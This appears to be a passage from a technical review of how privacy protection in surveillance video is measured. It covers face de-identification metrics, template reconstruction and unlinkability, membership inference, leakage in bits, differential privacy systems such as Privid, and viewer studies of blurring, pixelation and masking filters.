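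The most common shortcut for measuring identity leakage is to compare the templates of the original and protected faces by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two template vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the templates are unrelated.

Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, surveyed 112 methods of hiding faces and counted 69 metrics in the papers that introduced them. Only three were used for more than a quarter of the methods, and 60 for fewer than a tenth. The most common, at about 36% of methods, is the attack success rate, which here means the share of protected faces that a recogniser fails to match. The next two measure image quality. With so many metrics, a developer can easily find one that favours a new method, and a reader can seldom compare two papers directly.

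Under the survey's strict definition of the goal, no recogniser should be able to match the protected face to anyone. A low similarity under one recogniser shows only that this recogniser no longer links the face to the person. An attacker can use another, and the results can differ greatly. The toolbox paper by Wei and colleagues tested the same protected faces with three modern recognisers, and the table shows the percentage of faces that each one failed to match.

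| Protection | ArcFace | CosFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM, which adds faint noise to mislead software | 23.0% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| CIAGAN, an artificial face | 59.8% | 52.2% | 46.9% |
| G²Face, an altered face that a key can restore | 7.5% | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| k-Same-Select, a face chosen from similar people | 94.7% | 93.7% | 92.8% |

TI-DIM's noise can defeat a recogniser without removing anything from the face. It only has to change the direction of the vector that one recogniser computes, and in this test the researchers had tuned it against ArcFace. AdaFace still matched about 95% of the faces. k-Same-Select replaces the face with somebody else's, so all three recognisers failed on nearly the same share. A large spread between recognisers therefore suggests that a protection works against one recogniser but leaves the identity in the picture. Similar results across recognisers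 are only mildly reassuring here, since none of the three had trained on protected faces.

An average over several recognisers can hide the same problem. TI-DIM protected 13.5% of faces on average across three recognisers, but only 5.1% against AdaFace. The lowest protection rate is the relevant one, because an attacker who can try all three will use the one that works best.

The ordinary blurs in the toolbox protected few faces against ArcFace, 0.4% with the lighter blur and 3.4% with the stronger one. For a black mask, the match and protection rates on one collection of photographs are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the software found a face in only about fourteen cases and left out the rest. A tester should report how many faces were left out this way, because for most purposes a face that the software cannot find is protected.

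A method that moves face templates further from the originals on average may hide fewer faces. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, averaged the distance between original and protected templates over three recognisers, on a scale from 0 to 1. WeakenDiff moved templates by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.11 and 0.13 for two kinds of noise, but it protected fewer than 1% of faces, while each kind of noise protected about 8%. This can happen when one method moves every template moderately but none past the match threshold, and another has a smaller average but moves a few templates a long way.

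Wei and colleagues conclude that only three of the twelve methods in that comparison protect people usefully. These three hid 93% to 96% of faces at a false match rate of 0.1%. Seven others hid at most 27%, and two hid none. The researchers suspect that much of the privacy reported in earlier papers came from testing against only one recogniser, often an outdated one.

One of the three successful methods was TI-DIM, which had protected only 5% to 23% of faces in the toolbox tests, run seven months earlier by largely the same researchers. Those tests used different photographs and may also have used a different threshold or noise strength. It would be unwise to rely on a protection rate from one collection of photographs when choosing software for another, and even more so when choosing it for station video.

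An anonymised face can pass a direct comparison with the original and still lead to the right person in a search. In *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva (2025) describe a video anonymiser that compares the original and new faces with the VGGFace2 recogniser and generates another face if the distance is below 0.3. They count 29,997 of 30,000 celebrity photographs as successfully anonymised. Yet when they searched the original photographs with the anonymised ones, using the same recogniser, the nearest match was the right person in 4.1% of cases (more than 1,200 photographs) at one setting and 7.3% at another.

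An anonymised face can pass the check and still be identified by a search, because the search depends on whether the original is closer than other people's faces. Suppose an anonymised face lies 0.4 from its original and at least 0.6 from everybody else's. It passes the check, because 0.4 is above the 0.3 threshold, but a search still ranks the right person first.

The ranking of methods in this test also depended on the recogniser. With a recogniser trained on VGGFace2, four older programs had lower re-identification rates than the new one at its better setting. With one trained on CASIA-WebFace, the new program's rate was 1.7%, and only DeepPrivacy2 had a lower one.

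Some developers try to make the similarity between a protected face and its original as low as possible, but this can help an attacker identify the original. The similarity between two strangers' faces is usually near 0. If a program always turned a face into its opposite, with a similarity near −1, an attacker could find the original by looking for the least similar face in the gallery. A protected face should be about as similar to its original as a stranger's face is.

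It is more reliable to report how often a search succeeds alongside the success rate of random guessing. *Private Face Recognition Training Dataset Publication via Identity-Decoupled and Geometry-Preserving Face Distillation* (2026) does this for artificial training faces. Its attacker looks for the source of each face among 150 people, both by matching the face directly and by reconstructing it first. Random guessing would succeed 0.67% of the time.

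### Templates in storage

Blurring the video does not protect templates that a system has already stored. The most relevant requirements in ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, are irreversibility and unlinkability. Irreversibility means that nobody can recover the original face, or equivalent information, from the stored template. Unlinkability means that nobody can tell whether templates in two different databases belong to the same person.

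An ordinary face template does not meet the first requirement. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, trained a neural network to turn templates back into pictures. To make the training pairs, an attacker needs only to run faces through the recogniser and record the numbers that come out. They then tested the rebuilt faces in two ways:

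- Against the photograph that the template came from, 95.2% of the rebuilt faces matched at a false match rate of 0.1%.
- Against a different photograph of the same person, 58.1% matched at the same rate.

The second figure is more worrying because it means a thief could take a template from a watchlist and find the person in someone else's photographs. It also makes it less reassuring that templates from different algorithms cannot be compared directly, since an attacker who holds two such templates can rebuild a face from each and compare the faces.

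Websites store a scrambled version of each password, which nobody can unscramble, instead of the password itself. This works because a user types the same password every time. Two photographs of one face give slightly different templates, so ordinary scrambling would make them impossible to match. Template protection instead transforms each template with a secret key so that templates of similar faces stay similar. The operator can change the key after a theft, and two operators with different keys should have templates that cannot be linked. But preserving similarity might also let an attacker link templates across keys, so testers need to measure that risk.

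Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2018) proposed the usual measure of unlinkability in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*. The tester protects templates with different keys and compares them in pairs, some from the same person and some from different people. Each comparison gives a score s. The likelihood ratio LR(s) is the probability of that score for pairs from the same person divided by its probability for pairs from different people.

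The attacker also has prior odds, written ω, which are the odds that two templates belong to the same person before any comparison. Bayes' rule then gives

P(same | s) = LR(s) × ω / (1 + LR(s) × ω)

The local unlinkability score is the probability that the pair is the same person minus the probability that it is not:

D(s) = P(same | s) − P(different | s) = 2 × P(same | s) − 1

If the result is negative, D(s) is set to 0, since the attacker then has no reason to link the two templates. With equal priors, ω is 1. If a score is then three times as likely for templates from the same person as for templates from different people, P(same | s) is 3/4 and P(different | s) is 1/4, so D(s) is 0.5.

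The score for the whole system is the average of D(s) over same-person pairs, which equals the integral of D(s) × p(s | same). It runs from 0, where the comparison never helps show that a pair comes from the same person, to 1, where it always shows this. The table gives the calculation for an invented system with three bands of scores.

| Comparison score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | Likelihood ratio | Local score D(s) |
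|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 0 |
| Middle | 45% | 15% | 3 | 0.5 |
| High | 45% | 5% | 9 | 0.8 |

The system's score is 0.10 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.585, a substantial leak. The measure treats each score separately, so it would also detect the program that turns faces into their opposites. With that program, very low scores would be more likely for the same person, and D(s) would be high at those scores.

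Equal priors are a convention that seldom describes a real attacker. Suppose a thief wants to find one person from a police watchlist among 1,000 templates stolen from a shop, and knows that the person is there. The prior odds that any one of the stolen templates belongs to that person are 1 to 999. A high comparison score with a likelihood ratio of 9 still leaves the probability of a correct link below 1%, so D(s) is 0.

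About 50 of the 999 strangers will get a high score, and the right person will too 45% of the time. The thief has still learned something, because he can now check about 50 people instead of 1,000, and knowing when the person visited the shop might reduce that to one. Testers have a good reason to set the priors equal, since this makes the leak visible, but it also means that 0.585 is not the attacker's success rate.

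The result also depends on how the tester compares the templates. A comparison that doesn't account for how the protection works may give a score near 0 even when a better comparison could link the templates. Testing a protected face with only one recogniser has the same weakness.

### Whose images trained the system

A recogniser can also leak information about the people in its training data. In membership inference, an attacker who can use a model tries to find out whether a particular person's images helped to train it. If the images came from a clinic's cameras, a correct "yes" reveals that the person was at the clinic. Dinh and Jin cite this attack as one reason to anonymise photographs before training a model on them.

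To measure the risk, a tester gives the attacker an equal mix of images from inside and outside the training data. Accuracy is the share the attacker sorts correctly, and random guessing gets 50%. Many papers instead report the advantage, the share of training images the attacker identifies correctly minus the share of other images the attacker mistakes for training images. Random guessing has an advantage of 0.

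Accuracy and advantage don't show how certain an attacker can be about anyone. Suppose one attack flags 55% of the training images and 45% of the others, while a second flags 10% of the training images and none of the others. Both have an accuracy of 55% and an advantage of 10 points, but the first gives only weak evidence about anyone, while the second identifies one training image in ten with certainty. It is therefore better to report how many training images an attack finds at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

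In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) tested the membership inference attack on models they had trained on shopping records using commercial services. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against the model from Google's service and 74% against the one from Amazon's. The models sorted shoppers into types and gave a probability for each type. The attack worked because a model is often more confident about records it was trained on.

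A re-identification model outputs a template for each image, without confidence scores. *Similarity Distribution based Membership Inference Attack on Person Re-identification* (2023) describes an attack that infers whether an image was in the training data by comparing its template with those of a set of reference images. The similarities follow a different pattern for training images, which a second neural network can learn to recognise. The attack worked on re-identification models, so withholding confidence scores does not prevent membership inference.

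This effect is also why testers must keep the training and test people separate, and it means that a test on individual images may miss part of the risk. The woman at the clinic wants to know whether any image of her is in the training data, and an attacker is more likely to have a photograph of her from somewhere else than the exact frame the camera recorded. To measure her risk, a tester should therefore give the attacker new photographs of the people in the training data and count people rather than images.

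## Leakage in bits and differential privacy for video queries

Most of the scores so far measure how well one particular recogniser or classifier performed, and a better program might learn more. Researchers have tried to avoid this limitation by expressing leakage in bits, which can describe any attacker, and by designing systems with a proven limit on what anyone can learn from their answers. The usual guarantee is differential privacy, which suits questions about crowds much better than questions about individuals.

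### Uncertainty in bits

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Finding one person among 1,000 equally likely people takes about 10 such questions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the attacker starts with about 10 bits of uncertainty. When some candidates are likelier than others, the usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the attacker gives to a candidate, and the sum runs over all the candidates.

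*On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (Rebollo-Monedero, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, 2011) recounts how entropy became a privacy measure. Researchers on anonymous email first used the logarithm of the number of users, which treats every user as an equally likely sender, and later replaced it with entropy. Critics soon objected that entropy describes the average case and may be a poor guide to the worst case for a particular user. The two blurs with the same entropy of 4.32 bits illustrate this problem, since one of them lets the attacker guess right half the time.

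The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring the attacker's best single guess instead, as *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) explains. The vulnerability, V, is the probability that this guess is right, and the min-entropy is −log₂ V. Min-entropy leakage is the min-entropy before the attacker sees the data minus the min-entropy afterwards, which works out as

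leakage = log₂ (V after / V before)

Suppose a clip raises an attacker's chance of correctly identifying someone among 1,000 equally likely people from 0.1% to 25%. The chance has grown 250-fold, and log₂ 250 is about 8, so the clip has leaked about 8 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the person. The remaining 2 bits are the uncertainty of an attacker with four equally likely candidates.

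For a whole system, V after is the average over all the clips it might produce. The table compares two invented systems that each record 1,000 equally likely people.

| What the video shows | One guess is right | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear face in one clip in eight, and nothing useful in the others | 12.6% | 1.2 bits | 7.0 bits |
| Only the colour of a coat, with four colours worn by 250 people each | 0.4% | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |

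Shannon's measure assigns more leakage to the system that reveals coats than to the one that occasionally reveals a clear face, although the second is plainly more dangerous. Min-entropy correctly assigns more leakage to the second.

Min-entropy leakage can also miss information that a video reveals. Suppose a night guard makes up 90% of the figures on a camera, and the blurred video shows only whether a figure looks tall, which the guard does in 80% of clips and everybody else in 20%. A tall figure then has a 97% chance of being the guard, and a short one 69%. The attacker's best guess is the guard either way and is still right 90% of the time, so the leakage is 0 bits even though every clip has changed what the attacker believes. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes a generalisation called g-leakage, in which the tester decides what counts as a gain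 for the attacker. For a stalker who can visit five addresses, for example, the gain could be having the right person among five guesses.

Expressing a published result in bits can also make it clearer how much leakage remains. When Aufschläger and colleagues cut the rank-1 rate among 700 people by 73%, the leakage fell from 8.8 to 6.9 bits out of a possible 9.5. Because the scale is logarithmic, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one bit, and so does raising it from 25% to 50%, so a tester should report the success rate as well.

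The 6.9-bit figure still depends on the success of one recogniser, so it is a lower bound on the leakage, as is any figure calculated from an attack. An upper bound requires knowing everything the system can output. For example, one message from a sensor that sends only "fall" or "no fall" can at most double any attacker's chance of guessing correctly, so it leaks at most 1 bit. Ten messages could leak up to 10 bits, enough in principle to pick one person out of 1,000. Differential privacy deals with this accumulation directly.

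### Differential privacy

Imagine two databases that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular person's data. An algorithm is differentially private if it gives almost the same answers, with almost the same probabilities, whichever database it runs on. Anyone who reads the answer can then learn little about whether that person was in the data. Formally, an algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases D and D′ and every set of answers S,

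Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the probabilities can be, and a smaller ε means better protection. The table shows how sure an attacker can become that somebody is in the data, starting from 50%.

| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities (e^ε) | How sure the attacker can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
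| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The formula does not include the attacker's computing power, software or outside knowledge, so the limit also applies to recognisers that nobody has invented yet.

A system usually achieves this by adding random noise to the true answer. In the Laplace mechanism, the noise x has the probability density (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale is

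b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the answer. Taking the person out shifts the peak by at most Δ, which changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), or e^ε. The average size of the noise is b, and it exceeds 3b about 5% of the time.

If a turnstile counts passengers and each passes once, Δ is 1. With ε = 1, the published total will usually be within 3 of the true count, a small error when 1,000 people have passed.

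### Privid, step by step

In a database with one row per person, the sensitivity of a query is easy to find. A video has no rows, and one person's presence might change a neural network's count of people in ways that nobody can predict. *VideoDP* (2019) describes an early system for analysing video under differential privacy. In *Privid* (2022), Cangialosi, Agarwal and colleagues criticise earlier systems for having to find every private object in every frame, a weakness shared by blurring.

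Their own system, Privid, uses time instead. It lets outside analysts, whom the camera's operator need not trust, put questions to the video without seeing it:

1. The operator sets a policy for each camera. It protects anything visible at most K times, for at most ρ seconds each time, with a privacy budget of ε.
2. The analyst submits a question and the code to answer it, which can include a neural network of the analyst's own.
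3. Privid splits the video into chunks of, say, 10 seconds.
4. A fresh copy of the code processes each chunk in isolation. It cannot see other chunks or remember them, and it returns at most a fixed number of rows, such as one for each person it finds.
5. Privid combines the rows into a total or an average.
6. Privid works out how much any protected appearance could have changed the result, adds Laplace noise to match, and releases only the noisy result.
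7. Privid deducts the ε spent from the budget of every frame that the question covered. Once the frames have too little budget left, it refuses further questions about them.

For a simple count, with chunks of c seconds, the sensitivity in step 6 is

Δ = (maximum rows per chunk) × K × (1 + ⌈ρ/c⌉)

where ⌈ρ/c⌉ is ρ/c rounded up to a whole number. The extra 1 is there because somebody may walk into view in the last frame of a chunk.

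Cangialosi and colleagues give the example of a malicious analyst who claims to count cars but whose code looks for one person and returns as many rows as it can when he appears. The policy protects two appearances of up to 60 seconds each, and the code can return 20 rows per 10-second chunk. Each appearance can span seven chunks, so the target can add at most 20 × 2 × 7 = 280 rows to a day's count. If the query uses ε = 0.5, the scale of the noise is 560, which hides the 280 rows. An honest transport planner's count gets the same noise. Cangialosi and colleagues put the resulting error at no more than about 2,200 cars with 99% confidence, or about 2.5% on a road with 86,000 cars a day.

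The rule also protects things nobody thought to list. It covers a woman's coat, bag and gait because they are visible for as long as she is. It also covers a family walking together, because the formula allows for an appearance changing every row of the chunks it touches.

The operator has to know how long people stay in view. Cangialosi and colleagues labelled ten minutes of video from each of three cameras by hand and compared their labels with the output of tracking software. On a busy street, the software missed 76% of the objects but estimated the longest stay at 354 seconds, above the true 270. It also overestimated the longest stay on the other two cameras, which is the safer error for privacy. Half an hour of video is limited evidence, and an operator would need to repeat the check for each camera.

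### The noise on one pedestrian count

One of the tests counted people walking towards a university campus over 12 hours. The longest protected appearance was 49 seconds, the chunks lasted 10 seconds, each chunk could add at most 5 people, and ε was 1. If each person appears once (K = 1), the calculation is:

- chunks that one appearance can touch: 1 + ⌈49/10⌉ = 6
- sensitivity: 5 × 1 × 6 = 30 people
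- scale of the noise: 30 / 1 = 30 people

The reported count was 576, so the noise would average about 5% of it and stay below 90 people 95% of the time. The measured error was much larger, at 20.3%, and varied between runs by only 2.6 percentage points, less than noise on this scale would produce. Most of the error probably came from cutting the video into 10-second pieces, which makes it hard to tell where people came from and where they were going, rather than from the noise.

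The noise doesn't depend on how much video the query covers. Hourly counts of the same crowd would average 48 people, each with the same noise of about 30, which would make them close to useless.

Across the tests, Privid increased the error by 1% to 21%. The error was lowest for queries that involve no people or cover very long periods. Timing a red traffic light had almost no error, because a mask could black out everything except the light. Counting the taxis that passed two places on the same day, averaged over a year, had an error of 0.2%. Among the queries with a published percentage, the pedestrian count had the largest error. All of these errors are relative to the same code running without Privid, so they don't include people the detector would have missed anyway.

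*Privid* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports accuracy of 79% to 99%. IEEE Spectrum's *Protecting Privacy in Surveillance Video While Mining It for Data* says instead that the system gives the right answer "between 70 and 99 percent of the time", which changes the lower figure and describes how often the answers are right rather than how accurate they are.

Operators can reduce the noise with fixed masks. If a few people sat on a bench for an hour, the operator would have to set a very long ρ for everybody. Blacking out the bench in every frame shortens the longest visible stay. In three test videos, such masks cut it by factors of 1.7 to 9.7 while hiding only a small share of the people or cars.

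Analysts also have to share the privacy budget. If 20 analysts each ask for a campus pedestrian count over the same video, the expected error, as a percentage of the largest possible answer, is 4.8% for daily figures, 0.7% for weekly ones and 0.16% for monthly ones. The weekly figures would probably be accurate enough for a council planning a crossing.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Privid protects people from the analyst but assumes that the operator is honest. The operator holds the original video, so a corrupt employee, a hacker or a court order can expose it without the added noise. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a stricter property, pan-privacy, in which even the algorithm's internal memory is differentially private, as protection against intrusion and subpoenas. A system that stores ordinary video cannot be pan-private. The privacy budget also covers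 only queries made through Privid, so a clip that the operator publishes in an appeal for witnesses doesn't count towards it.

People who stay in view longer than the policy allows get weaker protection, because the effective ε grows roughly in proportion to their time in view. With the settings of the pedestrian count, a busker who plays in front of the camera for 20 minutes appears in 121 chunks instead of 6, which raises ε from 1 to about 20. Cangialosi and colleagues suggest that a shop might choose to leave its staff unprotected, since everyone knows they work there. That seems too relaxed to me as a general rule, because customers don't usually know which days an employee was absent.

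Repeated appearances add up in the same way. Suppose the policy covers two appearances with ε = 1, and a commuter passes the camera twice a day. If an analyst accepts a 1% risk of wrongly concluding that she came on Tuesday, the chance of detecting her when she did come is at most 2.7%. Over a week she appears 14 times, so the effective ε for whether she came at all that week is 7. The limit on detection then rises to 99.9%, which gives her almost no protection, although the 2.7% limit still applies to any single day.

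The same happens across cameras, because the ε values for each camera she passes add together. According to the paper, an analyst using ten cameras may be able to tell that she passed at least one of them, but not which one or when. Frank Cangialosi, the lead author, made a broader claim to IEEE Spectrum, saying that a person "will still be protected" however many cameras an analyst combines.

Combining many noisy answers weakens privacy because the noise averages out. If 100 analysts pooled separate noisy answers to the same question, the noise in the average would be ten times smaller. The privacy budget prevents this by making each answer noisier or refusing to give it. This works only if all cameras that film the same spot share one budget, as Cangialosi and colleagues recommend. For a camera that reports continuously, the operator must also choose how long a period to protect. In the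 simplest scheme that *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (2025) considers, the average squared error is 2 × (w/ε)², where w is the number of consecutive reports protected together. With ε = 1, protecting eight reports instead of one raises the typical error from about 1.4 to about 11.

Like k-anonymity, differential privacy permits inferences about groups. If a noisy count shows that nearly everyone who uses a side entrance is going to an addiction clinic, a man who sees his neighbour use it can guess why. This does not violate the guarantee, because the count would have been almost the same without the neighbour.

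The noise also makes counts of small groups unreliable. A noise scale of 30 matters little in a count of 10,000 passengers but would obscure a count of the 12 wheelchair users among them, and a planner might wrongly conclude that nobody needs a wheelchair ramp.

Privid cannot help with searches for a particular person, such as a missing child, because the purpose of such a search is to identify somebody. At a railway station, it could protect passengers from a company that studies footfall, but it could not make a watchlist search private.

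### NIST's guidance

In December 2023 NIST published draft guidelines on differential privacy, partly to help buyers judge promises that software vendors may make that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in their databases. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025. It arranges the things a buyer should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and lists "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system.

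NIST's slides on the draft include two hazards that matter for cameras. Noise affects small groups more, which can create or amplify bias, and differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data if somebody hacks the server.

The buyer of a camera system should ask what the vendor's ε covers as well as its value. A vendor who advertises "ε = 1" could mean that it covers one pixel, one 30-second appearance, one day or one person forever, and these guarantees differ enormously. The buyer should also ask what happens when the privacy budget runs out, because a vendor who resets it every morning gives a commuter much less protection than ε suggests.

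### A later system for traffic cameras

*BR-MoE* (Rezaei, 2026) builds on Privid's chunks to describe traffic scenes in words. Because a text description can still identify someone, the system first reduces each chunk to 12 numbers, such as the average number of waiting pedestrians, and caps them. It then averages them over a minute and adds Laplace noise before turning them into sentences, flagging those that are uncertain.

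Unlike Privid, the design draws every report from one total budget, so frequent reports soon need a lot of noise. With 2-second chunks and a policy that protects events of up to 2 seconds, the design's formula gives the pedestrian figures, which are capped at 6, a sensitivity of 0.8. Spreading a total ε of 1 over an hour of fresh reports, one a minute, leaves 1/60 for each. The noise scale is then 48, eight times the cap. A controller therefore decides when to use some of the budget on a fresh report and when to repeat an old one, labelled with its age. Rezaei has specified the system and proved its guarantee but has not yet run any experiments. As with Privid, the guarantee is for short events, so people who linger or return get less protection.

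### How a guarantee can get lost

A proof covers an exact procedure, and people who adapt the procedure may lose the guarantee without noticing. DP Pix, a method designed for single grey-scale images, divides a picture into blocks, averages each block and adds noise to the averages. To use it on colour photographs, Todt and colleagues ran every step separately on the red, green and blue channels. If each channel keeps the original amount of noise, the attacker gets three noisy versions of the same face, and the guarantee for the whole picture weakens from ε to 3ε. With ε = 1, the largest ratio between the probabilities rises from 2.7 to 20. Dividing the budget between the channels would restore the guarantee but triple the noise.

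*Privacy Blur* (2025) also changes the same method, applying it only to the private region of a picture. The rest of the picture stays useful, but the guarantee does not cover the coat, the background or any face that the detector missed.

Even a correct implementation of differential privacy may not protect the person. *Differentially Private Imaging via Latent Space Manipulation* (2021) argues that pixel-level methods provide differential privacy for pixels and not for the individuals in the picture. Suppose the noise hides any change to 16 pixels with ε = 0.5. Two people's faces may differ in all 10,000 pixels of a small picture, which is 625 times as many, so the guarantee against telling the two people apart has an ε of about 312, too large to give meaningful protection.

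DP Snow anonymises photographs by turning random pixels grey. It has a proof of differential privacy, but the proof compares pictures that differ in a single pixel. Hanisch and colleagues retrained a face recogniser, and it still identified more than 60% of the faces among 1,000 people. That is a leakage of over 9 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify one person in the group.

Privid's guarantee protects appearances, which is much closer to what people on camera care about, but it is just as easy to break. Ordinary tracking software remembers people from one moment to the next. If an engineer lets it carry that memory between chunks to improve the count, one appearance can affect any number of chunks, and the noise formula no longer holds. The earlier version of *Privid* lists subtler leaks. An analyst could write code that runs longer whenever it sees a certain person, then infer her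 presence from the running time or the computing bill. Privid therefore makes every chunk take the same fixed time, and an operator who removed the delay to get faster answers would reopen the leak.

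## Human viewers and the usefulness of protected video

A security guard sees people on a monitor, not templates or noisy counts. If a filter hides too little, he can tell who a passer-by is or what she is like. If it hides too much, he may not notice her being robbed. Researchers test for both failures by showing people filtered video and asking what they can make out. Software can run these tests faster, but its results do not always match people's answers.

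### Nine clips and six questions

*Subjective Study of Privacy Filters in Video Surveillance* (Korshunov, Araimo and colleagues, 2012) used nine ten-second indoor clips, each showing one person. Some of the people behaved oddly, for example by blinking three times at the camera as if sending a code, or by covering their face with a scarf. The researchers made three filtered versions of each clip, with the person blurred, pixelated or blacked out, for a total of 27.

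They divided 36 viewers into three groups of 12. Each group saw every clip once, with three clips per filter, so nobody could carry over a detail from the blurred version of a clip to the pixelated one. After each clip, viewers had 25 seconds to answer six questions, and could tick "I don't know":

- Three questions tested privacy: the person's sex, race and whether they wore glasses.
- Three tested intelligibility, meaning how well a viewer can still follow what matters for security: whether the person wore sunglasses or a scarf, or blinked at the camera.

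The privacy score is the share of privacy questions that viewers did not answer correctly, and the intelligibility score is the share of the other questions that they answered correctly. Blurring had the highest intelligibility and the lowest privacy, and the reverse was true of blacking out the person. Pixelation scored well on both, so Korshunov and colleagues judged it the best compromise.

Even the black shapes scored below 0.8 for privacy, mainly because viewers could often tell a person's sex from the outline. In one clip, the filter missed the face for a couple of frames, and that clip had the lowest privacy score with all three filters.

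Blurring also produced the most wrong answers, while blacking out produced the most "I don't know" answers. The researchers consider doubt less harmful than error, because an unsure guard can check another way but a confidently wrong one may send a colleague to stop somebody.

The scores are hard to interpret because the viewers saw no unfiltered clips for comparison. Only one clip shows a scarf and only one shows sunglasses, so a viewer who could make out nothing would score about 0.70 by answering "no" to all three intelligibility questions, but 0 by admitting it. Viewers were told to answer only when reasonably certain, so any difference between filters may partly reflect how willing people were to guess.

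### The same clips on smaller screens

Korshunov, Cai and Ebrahimi, in *Crowdsourcing Approach for Evaluation of Privacy Filters in Video Surveillance*, repeated the test online with 120 people, recruited mostly through social networks. On average, 38 people judged each filtered clip. Participants watched at home on their own screens, with no time limit for answering.

The ranking of the filters stayed the same. The researchers also calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for privacy was 0.85 for blurring, 0.94 for blacking out and 0.98 for pixelation. The correlation for intelligibility was 0.66, 0.98 and 0.82, respectively.

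The online viewers generally noticed less than those in the laboratory, so their privacy scores were higher and their intelligibility scores lower. Korshunov and colleagues put this down to picture size, which was 640 by 480 pixels online but filled a 1,280 by 1,024 screen in the laboratory. A filter can therefore look more private just because the testers used a smaller picture. It would be sensible to test privacy on the largest screen an attacker might own and intelligibility on the screen used in the control room.

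### Software in place of viewers

The next step was to replace human viewers with programs for face detection and face recognition. In *Framework for Objective Evaluation of Privacy Filters*, Korshunov, Melle and colleagues considered a system that counts passengers by their faces. Such a system needs to detect faces but not recognise them, so they used successful face detection as the measure of intelligibility and failed face recognition as the measure of privacy. They applied each filter to the face at many strengths.

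In good photographs of 100 people, pixelating the face in 20-pixel blocks cut recognition by roughly 60 to 80 percentage points, depending on the recogniser, but cut detection by only about 10. A black rectangle with an opacity of 0.9, which lets through a tenth of the original brightness, gave the best result. It reduced recognition nearly as much as a solid mask while keeping detection almost as high as weaker masks did.

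Korshunov and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the viewer studies, but the viewers had only seen solid black shapes. At full opacity, the software results matched the viewers' judgements, since masking gave the most privacy and the least intelligibility (face detection fell to zero). The filter that scored best with the software is also a poor choice in practice, because anyone can multiply the brightness of the darkened face by ten and recover a picture with about 26 shades of grey, before any losses from compression. The recognisers failed because they had been trained on clear faces and nobody had brightened the test pictures.

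The researchers also tested surveillance images in which the eyes were only about 8 pixels apart. Face recognisers already failed on the unfiltered images, so the filters added no measurable privacy against these recognisers, yet even a light blur reduced face detection by about 20 points.

### Eight filters at MediaEval

MediaEval is a series of workshops in which research teams work on the same task with the same data. Its organisers evaluated privacy filters in several years. In 2013 they used both software and human viewers, according to *MediaEval 2013 Visual Privacy Task* (2013), which describes one team's entry. For the 2014 task, eight teams filtered staged scenes of people walking, fighting, stealing or dropping a bag (Badii, Ebrahimi and colleagues, *Overview of the MediaEval 2014 Visual Privacy Task*, 2014).

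Three groups of viewers judged the same six clips from each team. The first was a crowd of 290 online workers, but the organisers kept only the 230 whose answers seemed reliable, or about 29 for each filter. The other groups were 65 staff of the security company Thales and an online focus group of 59 people, including some from data protection and law enforcement. These two smaller groups answered 12 questions. Five were about the content of the clip, so the organisers could check the answers, and the rest were about the viewers' opinions. The crowd answered a shorter version with seven questions.

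Each filter received scores for privacy, intelligibility and pleasantness based on the answers. Pleasantness measures how little the filter spoils the picture for the viewer. The table shows the results for two teams, taken from *TUB-IRML at MediaEval 2014 Visual Privacy Task* (Maniry, Acar and Albayrak, 2014) and *MediaEval 2014 Visual Privacy Task* (Korshunov and Ebrahimi, 2014).

| Score (%) | Viewers | Berlin filter | Lausanne filter | Median of all eight |
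|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Crowd | 69.4 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| Privacy | Thales staff | 80.0 | 61.6 | 46.5 |
| Privacy | Focus group | 78.7 | 57.3 | 41.7 |
| Intelligibility | Crowd | 73.4 | 73.2 | 74.9 |
| Intelligibility | Thales staff | 67.7 | 67.7 | 79.3 |
| Intelligibility | Focus group | 60.7 | 59.5 | 69.6 |
| Pleasantness | Crowd | 22.7 | 23.6 | 24.8 |
| Pleasantness | Thales staff | 46.0 | 40.7 | 69.6 |
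| Pleasantness | Focus group | 52.6 | 46.3 | 59.7 |

The Berlin filter turns each person into a blurred green silhouette with the outlines drawn in, and turns the silhouette red during a fight or a theft. It had the highest privacy score of the eight. It lost intelligibility in exchange, although the crowd hardly noticed. The Lausanne filter distorts the body and covers the face with a drawing such as a smiley. It beat the Berlin filter in only one of the nine rows, by less than a point. Its advantage is that someone with a secret key can restore the original video. The scores reflect neither this advantage nor the risk that the key will leak.

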